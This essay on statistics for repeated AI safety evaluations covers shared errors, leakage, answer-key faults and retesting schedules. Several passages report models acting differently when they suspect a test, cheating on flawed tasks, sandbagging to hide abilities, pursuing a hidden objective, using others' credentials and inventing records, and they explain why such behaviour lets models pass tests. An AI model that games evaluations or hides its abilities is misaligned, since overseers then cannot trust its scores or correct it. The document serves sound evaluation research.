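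If a tester publishes the counts, readers can apply their own priors. The company can also use the range of priors to see where more testing would be worth paying for. At 3 or 4 violations, running another 100 scenarios would probably settle the decision sooner than arguing about how many past assistants were unacceptable.

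## Errors that repeating a test does not remove

Running another 100 scenarios helps with a close decision only if they can reveal something the first 100 could not. Suppose the office assistant breaks the rule in 8% of requests, but the judge model misses half of the violations because it never checks text pasted into messages, so the measured rate averages 4%. Under the earlier rule, which flags the assistant at 14 or more violations in 300 scenarios, the tester would fail to flag it 68% of the time, compared with 0.8% if the judge caught every violation. With 3,000 scenarios and a threshold of 140, that failure rate rises to 96%. Extra testing makes the wrong verdict more likely because it brings the score closer to 4%, which is below the threshold.

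The judge's oversight is a *shared error*, a fault that affects every run in the same direction. Chance variation between runs averages out as the tester adds more runs, but a shared error stays the same size.

### How far clear rounds can lower the risk

Some shared errors hide a fault completely. Suppose 10% of systems like this one are unsafe, and 30% of the unsafe ones have a fault that the test can't reveal, so they pass every round. Each round catches the other unsafe systems half the time, and the test never flags a safe system. Out of 1,000 systems:

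1. There are 900 safe systems, which always pass, and 100 unsafe ones.
2. Of the unsafe systems, 30 always pass. Another 35 pass the first round by luck.
3. After one clear round, 65 of the 965 remaining systems are unsafe, or 6.7%.
4. After five clear rounds, about 2 of the lucky systems are left. With the 30 that always pass, about 32 of 932 are unsafe, or 3.5%.
5. Further rounds can remove only the last lucky systems, so the risk never falls below 30 in 930, or 3.2%.

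A tester who overlooks the error shared by all the rounds might reason that an unsafe system passes one round 65% of the time and therefore passes all five with probability 0.65⁵, or about 12%. A system that passed all five would then look far safer than the results justify.

| Clear rounds | Probability that the system is unsafe | Same, if the tester wrongly treats the rounds as independent |
|---|---|---|
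| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.15% |

It is a mistake to use 65% for every round, because an unsafe system that has already passed several rounds is probably one that the test can't catch. After passing five rounds, it has a 97% chance of passing the sixth.

In general, if the test can never flag a share s of unsafe systems, then however many rounds come back clear,

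posterior odds ≥ prior odds × s

With a 10% prior, the company can get the risk below 1% only if s is below about 9%. The tester can't learn how large s is from clear rounds, because safe systems and undetectable unsafe ones produce the same results, and so has to estimate it in some other way.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts. Their list includes the assumptions that the tester has considered every way the system could cause harm, that a system that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous ones, and that the tester has brought out everything the system can do. If the defence is inadequate, regulators would halt development. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so a regulator who applied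 their proposal strictly would halt a great deal of work. The list is a useful starting point even without that penalty, because a tester who works through it has to look for reasons why s might be large.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. If it makes the model more careful, every round of testing will make the model look safer than it is.

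Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in audits of its models. A transcript scores 6 or more out of 10 only if readings of the model's internal activity link its suspicion of a test to a choice it made. According to the system card (the developer's report) for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43% of that model's audit transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't use the 43% to correct the audit's other results.

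When Anthropic suppressed internal signs of test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour, such as going along with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, while other results hardly changed. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two explanations from Anthropic. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this in real use and the original results would be accurate.

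OpenAI found a difference in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

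The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make ignoring the warning the right answer, succeeded in only 22.8%. These figures alone could reflect other differences between the attempts, so Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it. They matched test cases with real ones only approximately and studied just six models, so the size of the gap between test and real cases is less certain than the effect of the guess.

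A tester therefore can't assume that awareness always makes a model look safer. It can also produce the same false alarm in every round.

A small independent experiment shows how quickly the problem can change between model versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Telling them that the task was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across a set of such temptations, yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a flaw. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, repeating the temptations would have made the model look honest each time, even though it can cheat on ordinary tasks.

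Better measurement may not solve this soon. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges its models may recognise tests more consistently than its methods can detect. The company is making its tests more realistic but doesn't plan to rely on them alone.

### Weak elicitation

A tester who uses a poor method to draw out a model's abilities will probably repeat the mistake in the next round. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from early cybersecurity tests. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of flaws of a common type. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Repeating the first test would have kept producing scores of around 5%.

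They conclude that tests can establish the least a system can do but not the most, because no method shows that the tester has brought out all its abilities. They allow a partial exception for misuse, where testers need only find every danger that an attacker could find. This may be possible if the testers have better access than attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training. That advantage is much harder to get when anyone can download the model.

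In more recent models, safeguards can also interfere with the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 refused some benchmark tasks. In one of Anthropic's products, an older model answered those tasks instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Testers had to decide whether to score refusals as failures, let the older model answer or leave those tasks out. If testers want to know what someone could do with the model after bypassing its safeguards, each refusal is missing data, and the same tasks are likely to trigger refusals when the test is repeated.

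The office assistant can easily send a file, so the tester worries less about its skill than about whether the scenarios create the pressures that lead it to break the rule. If every mock supplier is patient, repeating the test will not show how the assistant responds to an impatient one.

### Faulty answer keys

The answers a tester treats as correct may be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that Bjarnason and colleagues used for their 60,000 attempts. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its models often failed to solve and found that in at least 59.4% of them, the automated tests rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describe the results.

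About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, have faulty tests. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI audited only the problems that were difficult for its models. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each model ten times, which made their scores more precise but did not correct the error from faulty tests. The audit also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. A score well above 84% may therefore partly reflect a model's memory of what the tests accept.

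Faulty answer keys distort comparisons less if they penalise both systems equally. They can still reverse a ranking if one system has seen the expected solutions or tends to write code in the style the tests accept.

A test with an accurate answer key can still measure the wrong thing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes Anthropic's example of a test that counts how often a model refuses to discuss suicide. A model that always refuses gets a perfect score but doesn't help a person in crisis. Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests, and checking AI judges against human experts.

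### How information leaks between rounds

Some shared errors grow as testing continues. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of the office assistant. Each version breaks the rule on a different 8% of requests, and breaks it every time those requests recur. The tester runs every version through the same 100 scenarios, flags any with 5 or more violations, and reports every count honestly. There is about an 85% chance that at least one version will pass. That version will pass again if the same scenarios are rerun, because it does behave well on them. Only new scenarios would show that its overall rate is still 8%.

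The developer in this example learned only the scores. A developer who also sees the transcripts can correct the assistant's behaviour in those scenarios, or train the next version on them. The next round then measures how well the developer fixed known cases.

Statisticians had studied this problem before language models became common. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who tried to predict random labels, so that no method could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. By using the same held-out data both to choose variables and to test the result, the analyst reached an apparent accuracy above 60%. They proposed placing a program between the analyst and the held-out data:

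1. The analyst tries an idea on open data, and the program tries the same idea on the held-out data.
2. If the two results are close, the program gives the analyst only the result from the open data, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program gives the result from the held-out data with a little random noise added.
4. The program allows a fixed number of answers of the second type. After that, the analyst needs new data.

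Heavy reuse doesn't always do this much damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition programs, following the original method as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs kept much the same order, and a lead on the old photographs usually became a larger lead on the new ones. If years of tuning to the old photographs had caused the drop, the later and more accurate programs should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

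Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a bias in how the replication selected its photographs (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). Only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A new test set can therefore introduce its own error.

Language models may also have seen a test's answers during training, because their training data includes much of the public web. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models lost very little. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to lose more, which suggests that memorization explained part of the difference.

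Models that can search the web may also come across answers during the test. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), Anthropic reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. After improving its checks, Anthropic found three more unintended solutions and lowered the model's score slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents, it found 11 such cases and reran those problems with the leaks blocked. The agents still solved eight. A model that finds a leaked answer may therefore not have needed it, though these figures include only the leaks that Anthropic detected.

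### Keeping items sealed

Keeping the test items secret is the most direct protection against leakage. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation, in which outside experts provide private data and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The first tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in videos.

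The programme is still small. The road map NIST (2026) published at the launch lists three tests and results from one model, although the agency hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on other data.

Sealing works best when the tester also limits what developers learn from each result. Suppose the tester seals 300 office scenarios and tells the developer only whether each version was flagged or cleared. If ten versions in a row all have a true rate of 8%, the chance that the test clears at least one of them is at most ten times the 0.8% miss rate, or 8%. The limit holds because the developer learns only that the earlier versions were flagged, not which scenarios they failed on.

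This secrecy has drawbacks. The developer gets no help in fixing the assistant, and the tester has to guard the scenarios and eventually replace them. Outsiders can't check a sealed answer key. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public, but an equally faulty private benchmark might go uncorrected for years. Secrecy also doesn't help with weak elicitation or with models that recognise a test.

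### Using a different kind of test

A second test helps if it can reveal faults that the first one can't. In the earlier example, ten clear rounds of one test leave a 3.2% risk that the system is unsafe. Suppose the tester replaces five of those rounds with rounds of another test, which also can never flag 30% of unsafe systems and has a 50% chance of flagging each of the others in any round. If the two tests' blind spots are independent, the risk falls to 1.1%. But if the second test also can never flag half of the systems that the first can never flag, the risk stays above 1.6% however many clear rounds the tester gets on both.

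*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a test in which researchers take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next reply. The requests then resemble those the new model will receive, and they contain fewer signs that it is being tested.

This approach requires access to private conversations, which outside testers usually lack. As a substitute, researchers at OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and generated new final replies with five models. They warned that older conversations may not reveal current failures because people now use AI differently. An AI judge graded the replies, so a mistake by that judge could affect this test and a conventional one in the same way. Agents are harder still to simulate, because the simulation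 must also imitate their tools, and a model may detect inconsistencies in the imitation.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring of training and real use, and with other AI agents that search for failures. These agents have found models using credentials that did not belong to them and inventing records, according to Infobae. The search takes a lot of computing power, and because it targets places where failures seem likely, it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

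Incidents outside the planned tests can also change a conclusion. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. It had discussed this reason in its August 2026 Risk Report.

### Bringing in another team

Another team may notice a mistake that the first team no longer sees. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its work from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Such a review could find a faulty judge or an unrealistic scenario that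 would have remained in place if OpenAI had only run the test again.

Having outsiders repeat a test takes staff time and requires the company to give them access to confidential material. Their conclusions also depend on what they receive. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one, and Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, infers from METR's report that it could run few tests. If the outside team uses the same public test items, AI judge or assumptions about what could go wrong as the company, its agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

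The company could ask another team to write its own scenarios and scoring instructions for the office assistant before seeing the first team's. This takes more work than rerunning the existing test, but a rerun would repeat any errors in the original scenarios and instructions, which are the errors the company most needs to find.

### Planting a known fault

The tester can also check the test on systems known to be unsafe. The simplest version checks only the judge. The tester adds confidential text to 20 harmless transcripts and mixes them with the real ones. A judge that misses half of all violations would catch 18 or more of the 20 only about 0.02% of the time, so the check would almost certainly reveal the fault described at the start of this section. It takes perhaps an afternoon, but it covers only the kinds of violation the tester inserted.

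In a fuller check, the tester plants a different fault in each of several copies of the assistant, such as leaking files only when a manager is angry. Colleagues then run the complete evaluation without knowing which copies are faulty. This gives an estimate of s, the share of faults that the test can't reveal. If ten rounds expose seven of ten planted faults, the estimate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. With a 10% prior, the lowest risk that clear rounds could reach would then be somewhere between 0.7% and 6.8%.

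Even after ten successes out of ten, s could be as high as 26%. To show that s is below 9%, which is low enough for clear rounds to bring the risk down to 1%, the tester would have to plant 32 different faults and detect every one. Training that many faulty copies is expensive, and the tester has to keep them away from real mail.

Such checks have exposed weaknesses. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could not examine the model's internals or training data, did not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues trained some of a group of models to hide their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed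 because the altered models convincingly imitated weaker ones.

These calculations treat planted faults as a random sample of the faults that real assistants have. In practice, testers plant the faults they can think of, which are also the faults they are most likely to have designed the test to catch, so the true value of s is probably higher than the check suggests. Testers can reduce this bias by asking people who have never seen the test to choose the faults, and by including faults that earlier evaluations missed and users later found.

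## Repeating the evaluation as the system changes

The office assistant that passes an evaluation in March may have changed by September. The developer may have retrained the model, and the company may have connected new tools or rewritten the system prompt. Any of these changes can raise or lower the violation rate, so the tester has to decide when to test again and how much the old results still count.

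### When a new round is due

In the earlier example, one clear round lowered the probability that the assistant was unacceptable from 20% to 2.3%. Suppose each later update has a 5% chance of turning an acceptable assistant into an unacceptable one, and no update ever repairs a bad one. After k untested updates, the probability that the assistant is unacceptable is

1 − 0.977 × 0.95^k

This is about 7% after one update and 20% after four, which is where the company started.

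With the costs used earlier, the company should hold the assistant back once this probability exceeds about 4.8%. It should therefore test after every update of this kind. If each update carries only a 1% risk, the company can release two in a row without testing, but not a third.

Few companies know these risks well enough to rely on the formula alone, so they use simpler triggers. Testing on a fixed schedule can catch changes that nobody noticed, such as a provider altering a model without renaming it, but the next test may come months after a major update. Testing after a set amount of change is faster, if someone can measure the change. An incident, such as a leaked price list, can expose a fault that every planned round missed, but only after the harm is done. A company can use all three triggers and test at whichever comes first.

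### Anthropic's timetable and the European code

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for new tests after three months of improvements to a model or a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute". This measures a model's improvement by how much more training computation its predecessor would have needed to perform as well, so improvements from better methods also count.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and said the extra time had improved their quality. It lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

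Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept both triggers. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no better measure of the gains from fine-tuning and improved prompting. A model that met neither trigger needed no further testing, so an earlier clear verdict could cover a model with almost four times the Effective Compute. To allow for this, Anthropic required testers to forecast how much scores would rise before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could also permit an increase in Effective Compute of less than fourfold before stronger safeguards were in place.

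Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

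The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It combines full risk assessments with lighter tests at points the developer sets in advance, for example by time or training compute. A developer must update its report on a model when something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before making the changed version available.

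| Policy | Calendar | Change in the system | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Six months of accumulated improvements | Fourfold increase in Effective Compute | At the responsible officer's discretion |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Report every three to six months | Separate analysis of a significantly more capable or riskier model | No separate trigger |
| EU code | Update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Material change in capabilities, tools or use | Serious incident or near miss, including one involving a similar model |

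The EU code covers incidents more explicitly, while Anthropic's reports are public and the code's updates go to the EU's AI Office.

Anthropic has kept to its timetable so far. It published its first Risk Report under the version of the policy that took effect on February 24, 2026. The second, the August *Risk Report* (2026), was out by the middle of that month, just under six months later.

A report published on time can still be out of date. The August report had a coverage date of July 15, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a one-month lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. If the next report takes the full six months, the information in the August report will be about seven months old by then. METR found that the length of task AI agents could complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, it would increase roughly fivefold in seven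 months.

The separate analyses narrow this gap, but Anthropic decides whether a model differs enough to need one. Williams and Freund make a related criticism of the Risk Reports. They value the reports for transparency but note that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

Outside reviewers can reach a different verdict from the same results, but their reviews take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5, 113 days after the coverage date. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. METR had extensive non-public data for this review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) rests on much less evidence,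 because the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this second review, but it made no redactions.

### How much old results are worth

The tester can give less weight to results from an old version by counting each old scenario as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the old assistant broke the rule in 6 of 300 scenarios, or 2%, and the true rates of successive versions typically differ by 2 percentage points.

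1. The sampling variance of the old result is 0.02 × 0.98/300, or 0.000065.
2. The difference between versions adds 0.02², or 0.0004, for a total of 0.000465.
3. A fresh sample with this variance would contain 0.0196/0.000465, or about 42 scenarios.

The 300 old scenarios are therefore worth about 42 new ones, or 0.14 each. Even a million old scenarios would be worth only 49 new ones, because they can't show how much the update changed the assistant.

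If the new version breaks the rule in 5 of 100 scenarios, the tester adds 0.14 × 6 = 0.84 violations and 42 scenarios from the old results, which gives an estimate of 5.84/142, or 4.1%. Pooling the old and new results at full weight would give 2.8% and hide much of the apparent deterioration. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described a general form of this discount, the *power prior*, in 2000.

The plan should specify the discount for old results, because a tester who chooses it after the new round can give an old result as much weight as the company would like. It is safer to apply the decision rule to the new round alone and use the discounted data only to estimate the rate.

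Some findings carry over to a model's successor better than others. If a model can complete a difficult attack, a more capable successor probably can too, but a failure is weak evidence about the successor. Propensities can change in either direction, since new training may make an assistant more careful or more persistent in completing its task.

Scores can also change unevenly between models. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Someone who extrapolated from the first two scores would have expected a further decline.

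Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that its current models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. The August report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they did, past experience would be a poor guide when it was most needed. After a large increase in scale, the case therefore has to rely more on the other arguments, which include tests of the current models.

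For the office assistant, the appropriate discount depends on what changed.

| Change | What still counts | What needs fresh testing |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | Old rates, only as a rough prior | The whole evaluation |
| Further training of the same model | Old results, at a discount | A full round if the training could affect how the model follows rules |
| New tool, such as one that creates public links | Old results, as weak evidence about tasks that don't use the tool | Scenarios in which the tool offers a new way to break the rule |
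| New filter on outgoing mail | How often the model tries to send a file | How many attempts the filter stops, and whether the model finds a way round it |

Starting a new evaluation makes sense when a change alters the model substantially or creates a new way to cause harm. Removing a safeguard also calls for one, unless the tester has already measured the system without it.

For smaller changes, a tester might run the old and new versions on the same 100 scenarios and keep the old verdict if they behave alike, but this check can miss small differences. By the rule of three, even if all 100 results match, the versions could still differ on up to 3% of requests. An assistant's true rate could therefore have risen from 2% to 5% without the check detecting it.

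### False alarms over a dozen releases

Suppose the developer makes twelve releases a year, all of them acceptable, and the tester evaluates each at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the rounds are independent, the chance that all twelve pass is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%.

A simple remedy is to divide the 5% among the releases, about 0.42% each. In a round of 100 scenarios, the tester must then raise the threshold from 5 violations to 7. The chance of any false alarm during the year falls below 5%, but the chance of missing an unacceptable assistant rises from 9% to 30%.

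This is a bad trade for the company. If one release in five is unacceptable and the costs are those used earlier, the expected cost of errors rises from about $8,000 to about $24,000 per release. The chance of releasing at least one unacceptable version during the year rises from 20% to 53%.

More testing reduces both errors. The earlier two-round rule, which runs another 100 scenarios after an inconclusive count, lowers the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 12%, with a miss rate of 6.1%. With 300 scenarios per release and a threshold of 14, the yearly chance of a false alarm is below 5% and the miss rate is 0.8%.

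Dividing the 5% equally also requires the tester to know how many releases there will be. Dean Foster and Robert Stine removed this requirement in 2008 with *alpha-investing*, in which the tester manages an error budget across an open-ended series. In one version, the budget starts at 0.05:

1. Before each round, the tester chooses a false-alarm rate, a, that the remaining budget can cover.
2. If the tester clears the system, the budget falls by a/(1 − a).
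3. If the tester flags it, the budget rises by 0.05.

The expected number of false alarms is then at most 5% of the expected number of flags plus one. This is a weaker guarantee than avoiding any false alarm, and it allows more false alarms when a tester finds many real problems.

A clear round of 100 scenarios with a threshold of 5 uses 0.054, which is more than the starting budget. The starting budget is enough for three clear rounds with a threshold of 6, or twelve with a threshold of 7. A flag adds enough to the budget for about twelve more clear rounds with a threshold of 7.

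After a long series of clear rounds, the tester has less of the error budget left and faces a higher threshold for flagging a problem, so the tester is more likely to miss an unacceptable version that arrives late. The method is better suited to a researcher screening hundreds of ideas, for whom each false discovery wastes effort, than to a company worried about leaks.

The company could instead limit the chance of a miss by assuming that each release is unacceptable until the test provides enough evidence to clear it. To keep the chance of any miss below 5% even if all twelve releases had a violation rate of 8%, the tester could clear an assistant only if it had at most one violation in 100. About 60% of acceptable assistants would then fail, so the company would have to pay for longer rounds or accept a higher chance of a miss.

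### Changing the test without breaking the series

Eventually the test has to change, because its items leak or become too easy. If the tester gives only new systems the new test, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better system or an easier test. Rerunning some old systems on the new test shows how scores on the two tests compare.

In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision of its estimates of the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time. It expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also switched to different testing software and included older models in the new estimates.

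On the old tasks, METR had estimated horizons of 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 289 minutes for the later model, Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of 2.1. The new estimates were 214 and 320 minutes, a ratio of 1.5. Comparing GPT-5's old estimate with Opus 4.5's new one would have given a ratio of 2.3, larger than on either version of the test. All these ratios are rough; METR's original 95% interval for Opus 4.5, for example, ran from less than 2 hours to more than 20.

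Using the same tasks for both models doesn't show which ratio is closer to the truth. The new task set measures performance on long tasks better because it contains more of them, but another choice of tasks could give a third ratio. Reporting both ratios at least shows readers how much the conclusion depends on the tasks.

In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress. The finding of rapid growth still holds, but mixing corrected and uncorrected values could make a slightly better model look worse than its predecessor.

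The tester should therefore recalculate every affected result, keep the old values available and label each value with the version of the test and the analysis. This requires saving the raw transcripts. It also helps to run the old and new tests side by side on an old model before its provider withdraws it, since outsiders may not be able to run the model afterwards.

Evaluators also need to account for changes to thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research between its two Risk Reports. Under the July version, models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if the rate of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slow down does not count as a doubling, even if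 progress would be far slower without the models. Neither report declared the threshold crossed, but readers comparing them need to know that the definition changed. Applying both definitions to the same models would show whether the change affected the verdict.

A new round can also correct an old conclusion. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report revised the risk that Anthropic's models posed in February from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the platforms on which contractors rate the models' answers. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the missing bioweapon filters had raised real-world risk, but concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely. Someone comparing only the verdicts as first published would think the risk had risen between February and August, but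 part of the change came from correcting the February assessment.

### When the participants change

When a test involves people, the participants can also change from one run to the next. METR had this problem when it repeated a trial of whether AI tools make programmers faster.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

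METR began a second trial in August 2025, when better tools were available. The 57 programmers it recruited, ten of them from the first trial, contributed more than 800 tasks. METR reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

| Group | Change in working time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
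| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If the first two estimates were independent and nothing had changed, they would differ by at least this much only about 2% of the time. Better tools are a likely reason for the improvement, but both intervals from the second trial are consistent with no effect.

METR regards the new data as weak evidence about the size of the effect because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some programmers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took.

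Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length. AI halves the time on four of them and adds 10% to the time on the other six, for an average saving of 14%. If the programmer submits only those six to a trial, the result will be that AI makes the work 10% slower. Random assignment ensures a fair comparison for the six submitted tasks, but it can't show the effect of AI on the four the programmer held back.

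This kind of selection probably made AI look less useful than it was, and METR thinks the true time saving was likely larger than it estimated. The returning programmers allow the closest comparison with the first trial, but only ten of the original 16 came back, and they too could choose which tasks to submit. Recruiting more programmers on the same terms would have narrowed the confidence intervals but not removed the bias, so METR decided to change the design.
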